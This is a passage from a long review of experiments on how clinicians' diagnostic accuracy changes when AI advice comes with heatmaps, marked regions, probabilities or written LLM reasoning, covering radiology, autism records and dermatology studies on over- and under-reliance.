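Many participants may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and that only 31.6% had used clinical decision support before. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers suggested that clinicians may need more training and experience with explanations, and that text might describe a model's behaviour better than pictures. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

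That second step is hard because the heatmap highlighted bones but did not indicate age. To discover the fault, a clinician had to wonder why bones would matter for pneumonia, recall that bone density falls with age, and suspect that the model was scoring age. A clinician could have rejected the prediction without working this out, because the highlighted area was outside the lungs. But the heatmap still gave no help with the diagnosis itself, so a clinician who spotted and ignored every biased prediction would only have returned to about 73% accuracy.

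The survey format may also have affected the results. As in other vignette experiments, clinicians could not gather more information and were not responsible for a real patient. Their median age was 34. Most were not specialists in reading chest films, and a radiologist might find a heatmap over the collarbones more jarring. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, too few to learn a tool's behavior as the Thai radiologists with four years' experience had. The study tested only heatmaps, so it cannot show whether clinicians would have reacted differently to a written statement that age had raised the score.

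The vignettes without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have influenced the changes from baseline. These effects are less likely to explain differences between clinicians with and without heatmaps, because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to those groups and both groups read the vignettes in the same order.

Conditions in a hospital could easily be worse than in the survey. Khera, Simon and Ross (2023) warned in *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, an editorial published with the study, that ordinary time pressure would probably compound such errors. According to AuntMinnie's account of the editorial, they saw automation bias as helpful where a model performs well and harmful where it does not. Suman Pal, a hospital physician at the University of New Mexico who was not involved in the study, told The Hospitalist that clinicians need better training in the limits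 of AI. Jabbour's first recommendation was instead that researchers validate models carefully and find biased behaviour before release.

### Sixty patients and a wrong label

Three cases may be too few for anyone to notice a consistent fault. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and 30 "lowly sensitive", but the labels were meaningless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

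In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, with an average of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51.0 for the others. The correct answer was 50 for both groups.

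The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that did nothing. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the rest, and they rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

Following the labels also left the physicians with less evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so saw little of how that group did without the drug. However, treated patients recovered at the same rate under both labels, which the physicians could have found by counting recoveries. Hospitals can make such counts across thousands of patients, but a doctor on a ward usually cannot, and rarely learns the outcome as quickly as these physicians did.

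No physician in either experiment saw an explanation, and the wrong advice concerned response to treatment, whereas the Michigan models gave wrong diagnoses. Vinas and colleagues also recruited participants through an online survey platform that relied on people's own statements that they were doctors. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, so trusting it at first was reasonable. It is worrying that they changed their minds so little after seeing 60 outcomes.

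### Highlighted evidence in autism records

A text explanation can point to evidence that a clinician can check. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that reads a child's medical record and underlines sentences describing behaviour relevant to autism, such as little interaction with others. It matches each sentence to a criterion in the standard American psychiatric manual, counts the criteria and suggests a diagnosis. The software is close to a readable model, since anyone can see which sentences it counted.

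Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They were right 57% of the time with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had deliberately picked two of the eight cases because the software's suggestion was wrong. Participants made only ten decisions on those two cases with the software. Trainees got all four of theirs wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right.

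When the suggestion was correct, the order reversed, with trainees right 69% of the time and fully trained clinicians 56%. The more experienced group may therefore have been rejecting good advice as well as bad. Leroy and colleagues found this interaction statistically significant, but there were so few wrong suggestions that one or two different decisions would have changed the result. Confidence was no lower when the software was wrong. On a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident), it averaged 1.40 when the software was wrong and 1.31 when it was right.

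In one case, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, and the software suggested that the child did not. Of the six participants who saw that suggestion, two made the correct decision, compared with three of the six who read the record without the software. Underlining probably offers little protection against this kind of error. The software bases its suggestion on the behaviours it labels, so a wrong "no autism" usually means that it has missed some, and it does not underline the sentences it misses.

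The study had no condition in which participants saw the suggested diagnosis without the underlining, so it cannot isolate the underlining's effect.

### Written reasoning from language models

Large language models can explain a diagnosis in full sentences, which the Michigan researchers thought might help. Several trials have tested how physicians respond when such a model is wrong. The trials that planted errors showed every participant the model's full recommendations, while those that also tested an answer without an explanation relied on mistakes the model made on its own.

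*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 physicians with training in AI either error-free or flawed recommendations. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* in the AEA RCT Registry, lists the model as ChatGPT-4o. Despite this training, physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was also right less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

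The size of the gap is harder to interpret because nobody in the trial worked without AI. Some of the 14 points may come from the good advice one group received rather than from harm to the other. Also, no group saw the flawed diagnoses without supporting text.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), uses six vignettes, half of which include deliberate, clinically significant errors in the model's advice. According to Syfrah, one group sees the advice in its standard format. The other first learns how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets, then sees a colour-coded confidence signal with each recommendation. The trial therefore tests adding an uncertainty display to the advice, and again no group sees a bare diagnosis.

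In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning. They left the model's own errors in place. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

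Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors". When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the diagnosis with only a brief text followed it 25.0% of the time when the text was correct and 30.6% when it was not. Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, because the model was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it did not. Among cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this restriction left fewer cases in which it could have made a difference.

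The list of five diagnoses did worst. Radiologists who saw it adopted a wrong first suggestion 63.3% of the time when the reasons were correct and 80.0% when they were not. Each format's percentages come from different cases because the model made different mistakes in each (seven with the list, four with step-by-step reasoning). The gap between formats is still large, and doctors often recommend listing alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

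*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* showed physicians a model's diagnostic output on their second attempt at a case and its reasoning on the third, rather than comparing separate groups. When the output was biased, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and revealing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio of 54 on the third attempt and an interval from 7 to almost 7,000. Physicians who had just settled on an answer may also have been reluctant to change it, whatever the reasoning contained.

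*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of advice with and without reasons. In the study, 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital chose among five drugs in each of 15 written cases. Some students saw only GPT-4o's recommendation, and others also saw its reasons. The recommendations were right 73% of the time, and the errors were again the model's own. These were prescribing decisions, although the paper calls them diagnostic.

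The model's reasons raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the model was right in 73% of cases, the average effect was a gain of about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). The average would stay positive until the model was wrong in about 56% of cases. The invented heatmap example showed the same trade-off. Khanna and colleagues attribute it to the model's fluency, because the model writes equally persuasive reasons for right and wrong answers and readers take persuasiveness as a sign that an answer is right.

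The Michigan heatmaps showed no such harm, and their estimated effect on biased cases was slightly positive. This is possibly because a heatmap over the collarbones looks odd, while a language model's wrong answer usually comes with reasons that sound medically plausible. Experience may matter too. The students who lost most when the model erred (12.4 points) were the more competent ones who had been appropriately unsure of their answers, but they were still students. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a recent experiment on skin diagnosis in which practising physicians kept their accuracy when wrong advice came with a convincing rationale, while lay people did not.

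## Reader studies of heatmaps and marked regions in radiology

The Michigan researchers built a consistent fault into their models, and most of the clinicians who saw the heatmaps did not specialize in reading chest X-rays. Radiologists more often use a tool that is usually right but sometimes wrong, with no obvious pattern. Several experiments have tested whether marks on the image help radiologists working with such a tool.

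### Boxes and typical cases on chest films

In 2022, researchers had 220 physicians in the United States each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional tool called ChestAId. Radiologists had prepared the advice and explanations, but the researchers told participants that they came from a deep learning system about as good as an expert. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine, and three-quarters of the whole group were still in residency. Each received correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two.

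The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see either local or global explanations. Local explanations put a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis, while global explanations showed the patient's film beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. The physicians opened the film first, then saw the advice and chose to accept, edit or reject it.

| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a typical case | Difference |
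|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) | +7.5 points |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) | −2.5 points |

Accuracy was clearly higher with boxes when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95% interval, which treats every decision as independent, runs from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. Accuracy was lower with boxes on four of the eight films and higher on the other four.

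Physicians' accuracy depended much more on which X-ray they read than on the display. Only 8 of 58 physicians gave the right diagnosis when the tool labeled a broken rib as a lung nodule, compared with 24 of 45 when it labeled pneumonia as congested blood vessels.

With *e* again standing for the AI's error rate, the average advantage of boxes is:

**(1 − e) × 7.5 − e × 2.5**

Boxes do better on average unless the AI is wrong in more than 75% of cases. At the experiment's error rate of 25%, they are 5 points ahead. Even if they really did 11 points worse when the AI's advice was wrong, they would still do better on average until the AI was wrong about 40% of the time. A hospital choosing between these two displays would therefore have good reason to pick boxes, but no reason to expect them to help readers catch more errors.

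The experiment had no advice-only condition, so it cannot show whether either explanation was better than none. The boxes may also have been more plausible than a real model's, since expert radiologists drew them to imitate a good system.

Each piece of advice came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%, which the researchers picked at random. With correct advice, boxes helped radiologists only when the score was low and helped the other doctors only when it was high. The researchers suggest that high-confidence boxes swayed the other doctors, while radiologists distrusted typical cases that came with low confidence. However, high-confidence boxes were also drawn more tightly, so the difference may be due to how the boxes were drawn rather than to the score.

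### Measuring reliance without verification

The researchers also wanted to know whether physicians had checked the advice before following it. Their measure, "simple trust", is the agreement between the final diagnosis and the advice, divided by the number of seconds the physician spent considering the advice. A physician who agreed completely after 10 seconds would score about 10 percentage points per second, and one who took 20 seconds would score about 5. Rejecting the advice gives a negative score, which is further below zero when the rejection is quicker.

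Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpreted this as "reliance without verification" and warned that boxes could increase over-reliance. Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with a box and 23 seconds on advice with a typical case, but the shorter time may not mean they were less careful. A box shows the reader where to look, while a typical case requires comparing two whole films, so a careful check may take less time with a box. The accuracy figures are better evidence on over-reliance, and they show no clear difference between the two.

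Participants did not seem to notice the effect of the display. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnosis. A hospital might therefore learn little by asking its doctors which display works better.

### The same films without marks

The eight films and their advice came from *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal or emergency medicine. All the advice came from human experts, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI and the rest as coming from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the "AI" advice lower in quality, but the label made no difference to their accuracy. Both groups of doctors were about 40 percentage points less accurate when the advice was wrong.

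Gaube and colleagues showed each participant only two wrong suggestions. Among radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times and 28% never did. For the other doctors, the figures were 42% and 17%. The researchers concluded that some physicians are consistently susceptible to bad advice. But if every radiologist had an even chance of being misled each time, about 25% would have been wrong twice and 25% right twice, close to the observed figures. The result is therefore weak evidence that hospitals could identify susceptible doctors and train them separately.

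These figures imply that radiologists were right about 50% of the time when given wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38%. A group with the same mix of specialties as in the ChestAId experiment would average 45%, whereas ChestAId's users averaged 25%. Explanations may have made the wrong advice more convincing, but the two experiments also differed in their participants and screens. In addition, ChestAId let physicians adopt the tool's diagnosis by choosing "accept", which may have encouraged agreement.

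A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), compared advice with and without marks on the X-ray. The marks helped non-radiologists but did not significantly help radiologists. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could show that marks reduce under-reliance but not how they affect over-reliance. The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, called for research on "minimizing blind over-reliance".

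In a chest film experiment, Bernstein and colleagues tested wrong AI results with and without a box around the suspicious region. When the AI was wrong, radiologists made fewer errors with the box than without it, but still more than when they read the films alone. A box could help with a false alarm by giving the radiologist a specific spot to examine and dismiss, but it offers no such help when the AI misses a cancer. The result is encouraging but needs a larger test, because the analysis covered only five radiologists.

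### Heatmaps on mammograms and marks on CT

A larger experiment did not find that heatmaps offered this protection. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues had 92 radiologists grade both breasts on 15 sets of mammograms, for a total of 2,760 decisions. The radiologists used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast looks. The simulated AI's grade was wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts, usually by one point and sometimes by two.

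In one part of the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned radiologists to see the AI's grade alone, the grade with a heatmap, or the grade with a heatmap and numerical attributes, such as the shape and density of a mass. In the other part, all the radiologists saw every explanation, but some first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. Radiologists tended to follow the AI's grade whether it was right or wrong, even with the explanations and videos.

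The experiment split its 92 radiologists into seven groups, averaging 13 each, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also had to click a button to see the heatmap. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand around the areas most likely to look diseased, so they were unlikely to look odd enough to alert participants to a wrong grade.

Neither the type of AI output nor the type of introductory tutorial significantly affected radiologists' assessments in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a simulated-use study of lung nodules on CT. After seeing the AI's results, radiologists changed the nodules they had reported in 27 of 140 assessments, usually by adding one, and changed their follow-up advice in 12.

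### Radiologists given probabilities

Some radiologists perform worse with AI even when it gives no explanation. In a 2024 analysis of chest X-ray readings, Yu and colleagues compared individual radiologists' performance with and without the AI's predictions. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that the AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) note that the analysis found no clear way to predict who would benefit, and that years of experience did not predict it.

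The data came from an earlier working paper by the same group, according to Axis Imaging News' *How AI Tools Impact Radiologists Differently*. In that experiment, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but showing them its probabilities did not reliably improve their diagnoses. Their diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were confident and got worse when the predictions were uncertain.

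The working paper compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence according to the rules of probability. It found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same film.

To see why the second mistake matters, suppose that 20% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60%, and the AI also says 60%. If the two opinions were independent, each would multiply the odds of disease by 6, raising them from 1:4 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. But if both opinions rest on the same shadow, the second adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay near 60%.

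An explanation could help here in principle. A mark on the shadow would show the radiologist that the AI had detected the same thing, so its agreement was not new evidence. Neither the working paper nor Yu and colleagues tested this. The working paper proposed something closer to referral. It argued that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to a radiologist with AI help.

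### Brain scans

Ud Din and colleagues found that 35 neurosurgeons grading brain tumours on MRI scans gained almost nothing from seeing a heatmap in addition to an AI's prediction. Of the decisions they changed because of the explanation, 31% were changes for the worse, which cancelled much of the benefit from the other changes.

A larger trial on CT scans had more favorable results for explanations. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding in the brain. Each read the same 50 cases in three sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and annotations on the scan. Annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

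A trial with the same design and number of participants appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026. Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that the AI's advice was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading without AI (95% interval 1.49 to 2.28). With such advice, a reader who was right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time.

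This figure combines the benefit of the advice with that of the annotations, and it excludes cases where the AI was wrong. The separate finding that annotations reduced under-reliance is better evidence that the annotations helped. However, neither account reports that they reduced over-reliance, which they would have to do to help clinicians catch the AI's errors.

In both accounts, under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance. This result depends partly on how often the AI was right. With 40 correct and 10 wrong pieces of advice, a reader who rejects a fifth of the correct ones makes eight mistakes, while a reader who accepts half of the wrong ones makes five. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance could do more damage.

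*Calibrating Reliance* also found under-reliance to be the more common and more harmful problem, in simulations with over 300 medical professionals across six kinds of diagnosis, including knee MRI and spinal X-rays. AI advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, this order made veterinary radiologists less likely to go along with the AI. Under-reliance may therefore be less common with products that show their output from the start.

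### Estimating the age of a fetus

Explanations can also make some clinicians perform worse without this showing in the average. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The participants worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The model compared parts of each image with parts of its training images, and the explanation showed the matching regions with boxes and heatmaps.

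The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with the explanation. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and it could be due to practice because everyone completed the stages in the same order. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

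With explanations, six clinicians' errors fell, by up to 7.1 days, and four clinicians' errors rose, by up to 4.6 days. The clinician whose error fell by 7.1 days gave estimates within the model's range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% afterwards. Another clinician's agreement with the model dropped from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at the model's predictions. A third, who agreed with the model every time in both stages, said that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation needed.

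The study defined reliance in a way that suits numerical estimates, which are rarely exactly right. Clinicians over-relied if they moved towards a model estimate that was worse than their own first estimate, and under-relied if they did not move towards one that was better. Their reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, not a significant change. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

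No information collected beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit from explanations. Clinicians who did better with explanations were more likely to say afterwards that the explanations had helped, unlike the ChestAId participants, who showed no sign of noticing the effect. But ten people are too few to settle whether clinicians can judge if explanations help them. The task was also unusual, since sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring it. None of the participants had used heatmaps before.

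### Heatmaps in working hospitals

Only four of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review tested explanations prospectively in clinical settings. In one, 45 emergency physicians received an AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while assessing chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia. The review reports that the model was highly accurate but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. This result suggests that gains in an experiment may not carry over to a hospital, but it is weak evidence about heatmaps in particular, because the predictions themselves had no effect either.

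Another of the four, on narrowing of the carotid artery in the neck, found that real-time explainable AI significantly improved diagnosis at three centres. The carotid tool graded ultrasound videos as clinicians worked, which is quite different from the task of emergency physicians, who can use a patient's symptoms and other tests as well as the film.

### What the 2026 review counted

Ud Din and colleagues classified the effects of explanations in each study as positive, mixed, negative or absent. They counted only explicit tests, which used a dedicated measure such as a trust questionnaire or a comparison of diagnostic accuracy.

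| Outcome | Studies with an explicit test | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Protection against wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Higher trust in an AI protects patients only if clinicians trust only its correct answers, and most of these studies could not check whether they did. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, for example, ten radiologists said they were more willing to adopt a simulated cancer-staging tool when it came with any of three kinds of explanation. They also rated the explanations as useful for challenging the AI's advice, but these ratings don't measure how many errors they caught. One study in the review found that ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood an AI's output.

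The figure for diagnostic decisions is too favourable to explanations because the review accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no AI. The neurosurgeons' study counted as positive because of such a comparison.

Both positive results on safety came from designs that made clinicians compare alternatives. One showed ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed 16 readers similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Two studies had negative results. In one, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even though some cases had been deliberately misclassified. In the other, on breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered the accuracy of 28 clinicians. Colour-coded heatmaps made no difference to 16 orthopaedists. In the remaining study, explanations made six clinicians more confident in both right and wrong predictions.

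Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations show more promise than heatmaps. The two safety results fit that view, but both studies were small. The review's strongest evidence for examples is a randomised comparison in which 118 people preferred altered images to heatmaps, but those participants were not medical experts. The evidence is weak overall, because nearly two-thirds of the studies involved ten or fewer clinicians and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies at low risk of bias.

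The review's inclusion rules also left out some of the most relevant experiments. It covered only medical images, not explanations of predictions from patient records. It required AI-generated explanations, which excluded the experiment with 92 radiologists and hand-drawn heatmaps and would also exclude the ChestAId experiment. The Michigan study used heatmaps from real models, but it is not among the 51 either. Adding the Michigan and mammography experiments would bring the number of explicit safety tests to eight, still with only two positive results.

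## Skin cancer and skin disease diagnosis with AI advice

Dermatology researchers have compared very different displays of the same model's output. Most experiments use dermoscopy, in which a doctor examines a skin lesion through a lit magnifying lens that reveals structures below the surface.

### Probabilities, a malignancy score and similar images

Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and their colleagues recruited 302 readers from 41 countries for *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020). More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. The readers diagnosed dermoscopic images in batches of 28, with four images of each of seven conditions. Three conditions counted as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a group combining actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage) with very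 early carcinomas. The other four were moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas (harmless firm lumps) and blood vessel lesions.

Readers first diagnosed each image unaided, then again with one of four kinds of support. Three kinds used the same neural network, which was right on 80.3% of test images. The fourth showed how often earlier human readers had chosen each diagnosis.

| Display | Average time per image | Effect on accuracy |
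|---|---|---|
| AI probability for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| AI probability that the lesion was malignant | 5.2 seconds | No improvement |
| Similar images with known diagnoses | 16.5 seconds | No improvement |
| Earlier readers' choices | 4.5 seconds | Improved |

The malignancy score did not fit the task well, because a reader who sees "84% malignant" still has to choose among three diagnoses. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the score may be more useful for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

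The similar images took more work to use because the software showed the four closest matches for each diagnosis, 28 in all, and readers had to infer the answer by comparing them. Readers opened fewer of the images as the experiment went on. Ud Din and colleagues considered examples more promising than heatmaps, but this result shows that examples can fail if they take too long to use. Showing fewer images might work better.

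The most successful AI display showed readers an answer and the model's uncertainty, without an explanation. Readers who changed their diagnosis mostly switched to the AI's first choice, especially when the AI gave it a much higher probability than their own diagnosis. Readers who disagreed with the AI usually kept their diagnosis only if the AI had ranked it second or third.

### Wrong probabilities

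Tschandl and colleagues then gave 155 readers a mixture of real and altered probabilities. They altered cases that the network had diagnosed correctly by moving the highest probability to a random wrong diagnosis. Readers' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with the real output and fell by a median of 6.3 points with the altered output. Readers at every level of experience, including experts, were susceptible to the altered output.

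Real errors could be more or less harmful than these artificial ones. A network is often less confident when it is wrong, and the altered probabilities removed that warning. But a random wrong diagnosis may be easier to reject than a real mistake, since a network is more likely to confuse a melanoma with a mole than with a blood vessel lesion. The researchers tested wrong advice only with the seven probabilities, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation would have helped.

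With the real output, the least experienced readers gained the most. They changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, compared with 14.7% for experts, and tended to accept contradictory advice even when confident. Experts gained 13.4 points on images where they were unsure and nothing where they were confident. The researchers counted an answer as confident if it was faster than that reader's average. They suggest that experts should ignore the AI when they are confident, which would also protect them from some of its errors.

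### Turning a heatmap into a named feature

Tschandl and colleagues also used heatmaps, but for teaching. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the network relied more on the skin around the lesion when predicting actinic keratosis than when predicting other conditions. The researchers concluded that sun damage in that skin was a useful clue and taught 189 medical students to look for it. The students' accuracy on actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. They saw the same 25 test images before and after the lesson, and there was no control group, so practice may have contributed. However, most of the improvement was on actinic keratoses, as expected if the clue helped.

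The heatmaps showed which parts of the image influenced the network, and the researchers worked out that sun damage was the reason. Some newer tools name the feature directly. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. Seventeen used image-based explanations, and eight used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

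Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describe a tool that explains its melanoma diagnoses. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images of melanomas and moles, choosing features from a fixed list and marking where they appeared. The list for melanoma includes thick branching lines, grey patterns, and black dots near the edge of the lesion. The tool's network learned to detect these features, and the tool diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It then names the features and outlines the region that most influenced the detection of each.

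A dermatologist can check this kind of explanation against the image. A heatmap over the lower left of a lesion doesn't show what the network detected there, but if the software reports black dots in that area, the dermatologist can look for them. If there are none, the dermatologist has a specific reason to doubt the diagnosis. If the software named only two melanoma features, rejecting one leaves too few for a melanoma diagnosis under the software's own rule.

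In practice, the features are harder to check than this suggests. When two clinicians chose features for the same lesion, their choices overlapped by an average of only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a reader who cannot see a named feature may just disagree with the software about what counts as that feature. The software can also name only features on its list, so if it responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, it would have to report a listed feature instead. The outlines might reveal the mistake, but they come from Grad-CAM, which does not always show which parts of the image the software used.

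Explanations for moles gave readers less to check, because most mole features imply that melanoma features are absent. The software's most common explanation for a mole was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles a melanoma. This is little help to a reader who suspects that the AI has missed a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had used the term for most of the moles, and many participants disagreed with it.

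### Accuracy, confidence and trust

To test the tool, Chanda and colleagues recruited 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. Most diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart: first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and the named features. The AI's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles identified correctly, was 81%. Clinicians scored 66.2% alone.

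| | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis and named features |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Average confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust in the AI's diagnosis (1–10) | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis accounted for nearly all the improvement in accuracy, and the 0.9 points added by the features were not statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues report significant increases of 12% in confidence and 18% in trust, although the averages rose by only about 0.3 and 0.2 points on the ten-point scales. The percentages are probably larger because they average the relative change for each image, which gives a rise from 2 to 4 (+100%) more weight than a fall from 4 to 2 (−50%).

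In the last row, clinicians caught 37% of the AI's errors when they saw only its diagnosis and 32% when they also saw the features. This difference was not significant, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 point better with the features to 11 points worse. The features may have made no difference or done some harm, but a useful benefit is unlikely. The fixed order makes this less certain, because clinicians had already seen each lesion twice before they saw the features.

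The software also displayed its level of certainty, using phrases such as "strong evidence" for a feature. Clinicians' trust was almost the same when certainty was high (6.95) as when it was low (6.96), so the wording did not make them more cautious.

Clinicians with the most dermoscopy experience gained most from the features, while accuracy fell most among those who rarely used dermoscopy. In Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the least experienced clinicians gained most from plain probabilities. This difference makes sense because anyone can follow a probability, but checking whether a lesion has an abnormal pattern of lines takes training.

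### What dermatologists looked at

The same group found a larger benefit in a later study. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues tracked dermatologists' eye movements as they diagnosed 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and later with an explanation as well. Among 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse, and 22 did equally well.

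This version used a more accurate model and showed only the feature the model was most confident about. Participants also no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. Any of these changes could explain the better result. Practice could also explain it, because participants again saw the explanations second and on the same images.

Dermatologists looked more closely at the screen when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not it explained its advice. Without explanations, their eyes stopped an average of 19.6 times when they disagreed and 14.2 times when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. On cases that the AI got wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two displays, so there is no clear sign that explanations made dermatologists examine the AI's errors more closely.

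### Skin tone and bare suggestions

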